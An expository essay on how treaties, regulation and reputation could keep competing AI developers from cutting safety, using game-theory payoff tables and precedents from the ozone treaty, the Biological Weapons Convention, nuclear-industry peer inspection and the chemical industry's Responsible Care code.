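# Treaties, Regulation and Reputation as Ways to Coordinate AI Developers: Their Strengths Compared

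## How competition rewards AI developers for cutting safety, and three ways to change that

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing hardware. Each also has to decide how long to test a new model before using or selling it, how much to spend protecting it from theft and misuse, and whether to hold it back if the tests go badly. These precautions take time and money, so a thorough company may fall behind less careful competitors.

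Coordination here means any arrangement that lets all developers be careful without any of them falling behind competitors as a result. Treaties, regulation and reputation can each help achieve this. A treaty is a binding agreement between states. Regulation is law that a state, or a bloc such as the European Union, applies to companies under its jurisdiction. Reputation is what customers, staff, investors and business partners think of a company, and a bad one can cost the company money even where no law applies.

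Some AI developers are now calling for coordination themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reports that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. The obstacle, according to the paper, is that each company may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

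Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described how competition erodes safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The first company to build a new kind of system can keep its methods secret or patent them, win customers who later find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before its rivals. If one company moves money from safety testing into faster development, its expected position in the race improves and its rivals' positions worsen, so they have a reason to make the same cut. Once they all have, their ranking is roughly unchanged but every system is riskier. Companies can keep making these cuts until winning is barely worthwhile.

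Drug companies also gain from selling early, but they do not cut safety testing in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts, customers and the industry's own rules make a company bear the losses from its failures. Those pressures are weaker in AI because neither buyers nor regulators can easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. The argument that competition rewards cutting safety depends on at least a moderate advantage from being first. If being first is worth little, developers have little reason to cut corners, and latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clear.

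### Two payoff tables

A payoff is everything a developer expects to gain or lose from a choice, counted together. Take two developers, A and B, who each choose to be careful or fast. In the tables below the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The game here is a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), researchers developed at that American think tank in the 1950s:

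| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between care and speed. If B is careful, A gets 3 points from care and 4 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 1 from care and 2 from speed. A therefore gets one more point from speed in both cases. The same holds for B, so both go fast and end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Better information wouldn't change this, because A would do better by going fast even if it knew for certain that B would be careful. A penalty on speed of more than one point would change it. With a penalty of 1.5, a fast developer gets 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, less than the 3 and 1 it would get from care.

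Now change the payoffs so that a shared, careful outcome is the best thing either developer can get. Game theorists call the result an assurance game, and also a stag hunt or a trust dilemma:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice is to do whatever B does, so the situation is stable when both are careful or both are fast. Which of these happens depends on what each expects of the other. If A gives probability *p* to B being careful, then care is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Care is better when *p* is above one half. Trustworthy information that B will probably be careful is therefore enough to make care A's best choice, without any punishment.

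Such information usually comes from verification, in which others check that a party is keeping its promises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) distinguish verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged and works because a breach would be visible and the other side would respond, from a commitment device, which changes the payoffs. A public promise changes them slightly, because a company that breaks it loses credibility. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so their hopes for cooperation depend heavily on the race being an assurance game.

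The two games are also closer to each other than the tables suggest. Rivals in a real race meet again and again, and a developer that goes fast today may provoke everyone else to go fast tomorrow. Suppose that prospect takes 1.5 points off the payoff of a developer who goes fast alone. The 4 in the prisoner's dilemma drops to 2.5, below the 3 for shared care, while the payoff for both going fast stays at 2. The dilemma has become an assurance game without any regulator stepping in. (Degrees of care and larger numbers of players are missing here; formal models of AI races put them back.)

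### The dispute over which table fits AI

Much of this argument is about states, usually the United States and China, racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI at least as capable as people at all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed people. The reasoning also applies to companies, with some changes.

*Why AGI is not like climate change (2025)* argues that the AGI race is a lasting prisoner's dilemma, using the same numbers as above. Overfishing also starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint becomes the better choice for each fleet over time, because nobody profits from an emptied sea, everyone can see the fish running out, and the fleets meet every year. AGI may lack all of these features, since a lead compounds, a rival's progress is largely invisible, and the race may have only one round. A commentary from the Lowy Institute,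 an Australian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion but emphasizes fear. It argues that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out the harm a reckless winner does to itself. Let W be the value of winning with AI that stays under control, D the damage if the winner loses control, and *q* the chance of that happening. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, which is above zero only while *q* is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game, in which each developer prefers not to build if the others don't. The essay notes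 that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. One reader objected that W may be enormous for a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, which would raise the threshold.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the gap between the rivals. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. If the states are exactly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about who wins, then racing is the best choice against any rival as long as the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is best against any rival. Between those two boundaries, the states are in an assurance game. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower boundary falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.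 The 15% is the least certain part of the model, since it comes from surveys in which experts guess at events without precedent. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that winning the race is worth less than assumed, because rivals can steal a finished model or sabotage the data centre that trains it, so a lead may not last. They therefore cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. That conclusion goes a little too far. With their numbers, a developer that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. The payoff for racing alone would have to fall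 below 3 before a developer did better by matching a rival's restraint.

For companies, the closest analysis is by Fudenberg and Koh. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the leading model gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. If it is high, constant racing breaks down, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In a middle band, both racing and restraint are stable, as in an assurance game. In one example from that band, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it also races and 0.3396 if it slows down, a difference of about 1.5% that is enough to keep the race going. The starting point also matters, since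 a leader already far ahead of the safety knowledge may prefer to keep racing.

People may disagree about this partly because they have different choices in mind. *GT-HarmBench (2026)*, a test of how AI models behave in game-like situations, matches races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. If these matches hold, developers could adopt a shared testing method on trust alone, but an agreement to train more slowly would require more than trust.

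The two camps mostly differ, though, about how likely and how bad a loss of control would be, and how much winning is worth. *Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes that the prisoner's dilemma would start to become a stag hunt if racers came to believe they would probably lose control. But this depends on what each developer believes, and developers may disagree. If developer A has the payoffs of a stag hunt and developer B has those of a prisoner's dilemma, B will go fast whatever A does. A can foresee this, so its best response is to go fast too. A single developer that thinks little of the danger is therefore enough to spoil an agreement among worried ones. As Askell and colleagues note, any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. It therefore seems wiser to plan for a prisoner's dilemma and have some penalties available.

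### Five factors for cooperation

The same three writers generalised the tables. Call A's payoff *a* when both are careful, *b* when A alone is careful, *c* when A alone is fast, and *d* when both are fast. If A gives probability *p* to B being careful, then care is the rational choice when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*

Each of the five quantities gives one factor that makes cooperation more likely:

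- High trust: A is more confident that B will be careful (*p* rises).
- Shared upside: both gain more when both are careful (*a* rises).
- Low exposure: A loses less if it is careful and B is not (*b* rises).
- Low advantage: A gains less by going fast while B is careful (*c* falls).
- Shared downside: both do worse when both go fast (*d* falls).

Fines and lawsuits lower *c* and *d*, the two payoffs for speed. Customers can affect both sides of the inequality, because they may pay less for products they think are unsafe and more for products they think are safe. A company that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival reason to trust it back, and showing distrust does the opposite. A close race strengthens the incentive to cut safety, because a small cut can then change who leads.

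Askell and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in this scheme. Companies can be careful to different degrees, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. A company can also fail to invest in safety because it did not foresee the consequences, without having decided to cheat.

### The compliance condition

The five factors describe when cooperation is likely in general. To compare a treaty with a fine or a scandal, it helps to have all the losses from one breach on a single scale. The compliance condition is a simple device for this purpose, a rule of thumb and not a finding from the literature. A developer keeps a rule when

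*p*₁·F + *p*₂·R + *p*₃·V > G

G is what the developer gains by breaking the rule, for instance by releasing a model some months early. F is the legal penalty. R is the reputational penalty, or what the developer loses when customers, staff, investors or partners react to its conduct. V is what rivals' restraint is worth to the developer, which it loses if they stop being careful in response to the breach. Each *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that the loss in question follows.

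Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that if a party loses more by breaking an international agreement than by keeping it, the careful party has the competitive advantage.

Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by skipping a required round of tests, and faces these losses (all figures invented):

| Loss | Size | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal penalty (F) | $0.5bn | 0.4 | $0.2bn |
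| Reputational penalty (R) | $2bn | 0.1 | $0.2bn |
| End of rivals' restraint (V) | $3bn | 0.2 | $0.6bn |

The expected losses sum to exactly $1 billion, so they only just offset the gain from skipping the tests. Weakening any one of them would make skipping the tests pay. For example, if the chance of a fine drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the total falls to $0.95 billion. Raising the chance of a customer backlash by ten percentage points would add $0.2 billion, as much as doubling the fine. If rivals are already racing, V is zero and the remaining losses come to $0.4 billion. The fine and the damage to reputation, which looked adequate when rivals showed restraint, are then far too small to deter the developer.

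Regulation changes F directly, and inspections or reporting duties raise *p*₁. Pledges, public safety grades and press coverage affect R and *p*₂. A treaty's special contribution is to V, since it can secure restraint from rivals in other countries, and treaty inspections raise *p*₃. But a treaty does not by itself bind companies. Each state that joins has to bind its own, normally by law, so a treaty reaches a developer partly as a legal penalty at home. If a government signs the treaty but passes no such law, F does not change. The three terms also affect one another. For example, a fine draws press coverage, which alerts rivals to the breach.

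Penalties imposed after an accident cannot undo a catastrophe, and they can deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. Imagine a developer worth $20 billion that can save $0.5 billion by skipping a test, which raises the chance of an accident with $500 billion of damage by one percentage point. Skipping the test adds $5 billion in expected damage. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss rises by only $0.2 billion, and skipping the test looks profitable. Askell and colleagues expected companies to give such extreme risks too little weight for this reason. They added that liability works only if the accident is not catastrophic, the law keeps up with the technology, and courts can enforce their judgments.

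A rule that penalizes a company before any harm occurs avoids part of this problem. In the same example, a $0.6 billion fine for skipping the test would be enough to deter the company if detection were near-certain, and the company could pay it. So the timing of a penalty matters about as much as its size.

### Enforcement, speed and coverage

Three tests follow from the condition, and each applies to treaties, regulation and reputation alike.

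Enforcement depends on who can detect a breach, who can punish it, and how much the punishment harms the developer. A large fine has a *p*₁ of zero if nobody can trigger it, and even a breach that everyone notices may do the developer little harm if its customers stay.

Speed covers both the time from a rule's first proposal to its taking effect and the time from a breach to its first consequence. Fudenberg and Koh show why the second matters even among rivals who want restraint. In one version of their model, each firm can see what the other has built only after a fixed delay, as happens when companies use new models internally before release. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In part of the middle band of risk, restraint survives only if the delay stays below a certain length.

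Coverage means which developers, countries and activities (training, testing, internal use and release) a mechanism reaches. A rule that applies only from release doesn't cover a model its developer already uses internally. Gaps between countries matter because AI companies can relocate fairly easily. Askell and colleagues worried that national rules might therefore lead governments to compete to offer the lightest ones. A developer outside the rules faces no legal penalty under them, and its freedom to go fast also reduces V for every developer inside.

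## Four precedents from ozone, biological weapons, nuclear power and chemicals

Four earlier attempts by governments and companies to restrain competitors offer useful comparisons for AI. Two are treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer and threatened countries outside it with trade bans, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came with no inspections and almost no penalties. The other two are American industry schemes. Nuclear power companies that ignored their industry's inspectors risked action by a regulator and an insurer, while chemical companies that ignored their industry's code risked little more than embarrassment. In both pairs, the arrangement with penalties worked better. But the pairs also differ in other ways, such as how easily outsiders can detect a breach, so penalties may not fully explain the results.

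### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a general treaty in Vienna in March 1985, but it set no limits on production. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed to limit production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. It took effect in January 1989, about fifteen years after the first warning but less than four after the report of the hole.

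The incentives resembled those of a prisoner's dilemma. A country that kept making CFCs got all the profit but bore only part of the damage, because CFCs harm the ozone layer equally wherever they escape. A country that stayed out of the treaty could even gain by taking over production that members had given up.

The protocol addressed this by restricting trade with non-members. Under the original clause, which the UN Environment Programme reproduces in *Article 4*, each member had to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Within three years, the members were to list products containing the gases and then stop importing those from non-members as well. Within five, they were to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the gases but not containing them. They also promised not to subsidize or insure exports of CFC technology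 to non-members. A non-member could avoid the import bans if it had reported its data and the members agreed that it was fully complying with the limits, so the penalty depended on how a country behaved.

The protocol's trade ban was meant to draw countries into the treaty and to stop factories from moving to countries outside it. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more.

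Poorer countries had a reasonable complaint, since richer ones had caused most of the damage and now wanted everyone to give up a cheap technology. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund, paid for by the richer ones, to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. India shows how the ban and the fund worked together. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to expand its use and production of CFCs and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, when the ban was shrinking its potential export market and members were offering to help pay for the change. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Every member of the United Nations eventually did.

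### How air monitoring exposed a breach

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foams, by 2010. They report their own production, so a government could in principle hide a breach or fail to notice one. But the gas ends up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, explains how scientists detect CFC-11 emissions. Two independent networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. Natural processes destroy about 2% of it each year, so without new emissions its concentration would fall at about that rate. Between 2014 and 2018 it fell by only 0.5% a year, so new emissions were replacing most of what was lost. Scientists expected some emissions from leaking old foams and cooling equipment,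 but they expected these to decline. In 2018 a team led by NOAA's Stephen Montzka announced that emissions had risen since 2012, probably because somebody was making CFC-11 again.

Researchers used wind data to trace polluted air measured at two stations in East Asia back to its source. They attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then investigators had found 18 Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make foam, according to HVACR News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The Chinese environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties. The science news service idw describes Chinese reports of arrests, seizures and demolished factories, although inspectors found far less of the gas than the air measurements implied.

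Emissions then fell back quickly, as NOAA's estimates show (in thousands of tonnes a year):

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Estimates of global CFC-11 emissions are uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes a year either way, mostly because the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere isn't known precisely. Estimates of the change between periods are more reliable. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably explains the fall in emissions, which came before the pandemic slowed the world economy. Eastern China accounts for roughly 60% of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the remaining sources, because large parts of the world have no monitoring stations close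 enough to detect them.

The monitoring caught the breach, but scientists announced it only about five years after it began. The response then took only a year or so. Meanwhile, the illegal production had added somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to foams and equipment, which will leak it for years.

The trade ban on non-members played no direct part, since China was a member. Foreign scientists and campaigners made the breach of the treaty public, and the resulting pressure led the Chinese government to punish its own companies under domestic law. None of this would have happened so soon without independent measurements.

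### Was ozone an easy case?

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has long warned against expecting other treaties to match the ozone success. His paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that no country can force another to join a treaty or stay in one. An agreement therefore has to be "self-enforcing", meaning each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out. In his models, such agreements tend to attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would have done anyway.

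Protecting the ozone layer may have been worthwhile for a country even if it acted alone, because substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheap and the damage was severe. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, even if no other country joined in. If most countries were in a similar position, the trade ban may have pressed them to do what they already had good reason to do.

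A small model makes the objection easier to assess. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) present Barrett's later work as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a simple version, each of N countries decides whether to cut its emissions. A cut costs the country *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit *b*. If *b* is greater than *c*, each country cuts without a treaty. If *c* is greater than *b* but less than N times *b*, all countries gain if they all cut, but each is better off leaving the cuts to the others.

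Suppose there are 100 countries, *b* is 1 and *c* is 20 (invented numbers). If all of them cut, each gets 100 − 20 = 80, but any one country would gain 19 by not cutting. A substitute that brought the cost below 1 would remove the dilemma.

Adding a trade ban that lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5 for each country inside the treaty turns the dilemma into an assurance game. With *n* members, a country loses 0.5*n* by staying out, so every country wants to join when *n* is above 38 and none does when it is below. A payment of 10 to each new member would lower the threshold from 38 to 18.

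In this model, the ban cannot induce the first countries to join. They need other reasons, such as being large and suffering much of the damage themselves. Barrett's objection is strong at this stage, when cheap substitutes matter a great deal. But it explains less well why India, which was planning to make more CFCs, changed its mind once it faced the ban and could expect help from the fund.

Some economists went further than Barrett and argued that the protocol only committed countries to what they would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tested this claim by comparing expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation, and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Low costs probably got the agreement started, and the ban and the fund probably brought in the more reluctant countries.

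Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and considers trade restrictions as one way to do so. He worries that other countries may not believe a threat of severe restrictions, because a government that blocks trade also harms its own importers and consumers and so may back down. The ozone treaty's trade ban was probably easier to believe because CFCs made up only a small part of world trade.

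AI has some of the features that helped with ozone. A few companies make the most capable models, much as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. AI companies also depend on advanced chips from a handful of suppliers, so refusing to sell chips to countries outside a treaty could hurt developers there. Unlike CFCs, however, more capable models have no cheap substitute, and a chip ban would hurt a state with its own chip industry much less. Whether states would gain by acting alone depends on the risk of losing control of AI, which is disputed.

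Violations would also be harder to detect. Training a model releases no distinctive gas that spreads around the world, although the largest data centres use enough electricity to be hard to conceal. AI treaty drafts therefore have to provide for inspections or other checks that the ozone treaty did not need.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for use as weapons. It covers any germs held in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing particular ones. The ban also covers new techniques, because lawyers generally read international rules as applying to any technology, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains.

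The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't assign anyone to check that members comply. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action. One permanent member was the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate the treaty and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies.

The Soviet government was secretly expanding its weapons programme at the time. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that appeared to do civilian work on medicines and vaccines. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said publicly in 1980 that it suspected a leak from the site, but it had no right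 to inspect it. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the network's work, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme had existed.

This breach lasted about two decades, and the treaty never led to any penalty. In the compliance condition, nearly all the terms for what a violator stood to lose were close to zero. Soviet leaders also appear to have believed that the United States was cheating. If so, they placed little value on American restraint, because they did not think it existed. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, and inspections might have corrected their mistake.

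From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add some of the checks the treaty lacked. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to them, and faced investigations if another member accused them of a breach. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would still miss determined cheats, because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory, and that visits would expose defence work and commercial secrets. Supporters replied that imperfect checks would at least make cheating riskier. Both points may well have been right, and the two sides disagreed partly about how much secrecy to give up for a modest improvement in detection.

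The same difficulties would arise with AI. A single model can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes, inspectors cannot tell which from outside a building, and if they see enough to judge, they might also see valuable secrets. AI may be the harder case because the most capable models earn their developers large sums and governments expect military advantages from them. Many states had little use for biological weapons, which are difficult to aim and control, so they lost little by giving them up. But training a leading model takes a great deal of specialized hardware, while a weapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building. This makes it easier to find where a model is trained than to find out what its developer does with it afterward.

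### What treaties achieve on average

Two treaties can't show how treaties usually turn out. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) provide the broadest evidence in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. Out of 24,096 records they found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail for a combined statistical analysis. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with one of the researchers.

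The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result to a common scale that relates the size of an effect to its uncertainty. It then looked at six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only treaties on trade and finance had consistent effects in the intended direction. Some human rights treaties even seemed to go with worse outcomes, such as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards while expecting few consequences if they break them.

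Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had an enforcement mechanism, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because members already have a strong interest in keeping their trading partners. The study's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, specified the comparisons by enforcement and by field before the researchers saw the data.

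A treaty with no measured effect may still have one that the studies were too weak to detect. More importantly, Barrett's objection applies to these dozens of treaties too. States choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly in agreements they already intend to keep. In that case, the enforcement clause would reflect their commitment rather than cause it. The study supports giving priority to enforcement, but it can't show how much an added penalty would improve a treaty that states do not want to keep.

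The finding on transparency also seems to conflict with the CFC-11 case, in which public information mattered so much. But many transparency rules only require governments to report on themselves. Transparency may do little unless, as in the CFC-11 case, independent scientists can check those reports and the government concerned is willing to act on what they find.

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to have larger effects, possibly because a large group has to weaken the text until everyone agrees. An AI treaty could begin with very few countries, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Treaties' effects looked larger when measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. The attention around negotiations may therefore change behaviour before any legal duty applies, which would mean that treaties start to work somewhat sooner than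 their official dates suggest.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December American nuclear power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another's plants, though no law required it. The other three arrangements took longer to form.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, gives the reason in its title. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against the whole industry, so each company's future depended on the least careful operator. The companies were also directly linked financially, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, a blogger who is very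 critical of government nuclear regulators, argues that Three Mile Island made companies realize they were in effect insuring each other.

INPO examines each plant with teams of experienced staff, many from other companies, who know what good practice looks like and where problems tend to go unnoticed. It keeps its report private but shares the plant's rating with the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it and could suffer from its mistakes. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the combination of tough private reviews and involvement by chief executives, not to federal authority, fines or public shame.

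Others think outside pressure mattered more. Devanney says a plant that left INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could also shut a plant down, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in later work. INPO twice gave the NRC its findings on a plant, and one case ended in a shutdown.

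The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not have been much of a threat to the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused it of giving in to the industry, and quoted an NRC official who said in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. But even a regulator that rarely acts can be a serious threat if it can stop a reactor from earning money, because a small chance of a very large loss may be enough to make a company listen to its peers. How much the threat contributed is hard to measure, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out.

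American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and over 90% by the late 2000s, but these figures measure reliability more directly than safety. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and changes in the electricity market gave owners other reasons to run their plants better. Since every American nuclear power company joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with. The case for INPO rests mostly on Rees's detailed history, which describes the mechanism convincingly but doesn't show how large its effect was.

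AI developers resemble nuclear companies in that there are few of them, a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all, and their own staff are among the few people who can judge a rival's precautions. But most power companies in INPO's early years had a local monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant. AI developers compete directly, and a team inspecting a rival might come away with valuable research. American AI developers do not need an operating licence that a regulator could suspend, and no law makes them pay for each other's accidents. They could copy INPO's inspections fairly quickly, but they could not, on their own, create the penalties that back those inspections.

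### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry also acted to protect its reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans tended to blame the whole industry for such events. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. Nash, who has compared industry codes, finds that trade associations impose them in industries that people see as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made such a code, called Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

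Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended practices, on matters from pollution to emergency planning, but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but competition law gave it little room to impose other penalties. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and a decade later the association had not expelled anyone for ignoring the code.

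In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could compare the two groups because a federal law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The scheme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

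King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous kind counted the same as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Because large plants pollute more than small ones, they then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally cause, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size. A company counted as improving if its score was better the next year.

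Dirtier companies were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known ones. A code without checks may attract poor performers because membership helps them look like everyone else. If something goes wrong, they can also say they were following accepted practice.

In the main comparison, members improved more slowly after joining than non-members with similar characteristics, by about a ninth of the usual spread in yearly changes. The difference was clearer in total toxic emissions. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2.

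King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time. In that test, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. But the test used little data, because it depended on the few companies that joined or left the scheme during the period. The evidence that the scheme failed to speed up its members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed that improvement.

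These data show little sign that the code itself made members cleaner, though other explanations remain possible. Members may have reported their pollution more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The code may have led campaigners to put more pressure on companies outside it. It may also have improved emergency planning or worker safety, which the study did not measure. The scheme did not prevent progress, since the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period.

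King and Lenox think the kind of harm may be part of the reason. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly if people find out. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving what the public thinks of them, without reducing the pollution. AI developers have a more direct stake in safety, because a catastrophe could destroy their business or do worse. But for smaller failures, and for risks that may never materialize, they too may find it cheaper to reassure the public than to change what they do. Pledges by AI companies are open to the same problem if each company sets its own targets and judges whether it has met them.

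The study ends by suggesting that industry schemes need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier, or journalists and campaign groups with good data. These outsiders must know enough to spot poor performers and be independent of the industry's interests. Chemical pollution was unusually easy to study because the law already required every large plant to report it in the same units. There is no comparable measure of how safe an AI developer is, so nobody can yet run the same test on a safety code for AI.

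## What simulated AI races show about fines, rewards and pledges

Because nobody can yet measure how well safety rules work on AI developers, some researchers simulate the race. They specify how much a developer gains from being careful and from being fast, and have a population of simulated developers copy the most successful strategies. Then they add a penalty, a reward or a pledge to see what changes. These simulations can show what a policy needs in order to work, but they can't predict what real companies will do.

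### A race with safe and unsafe teams

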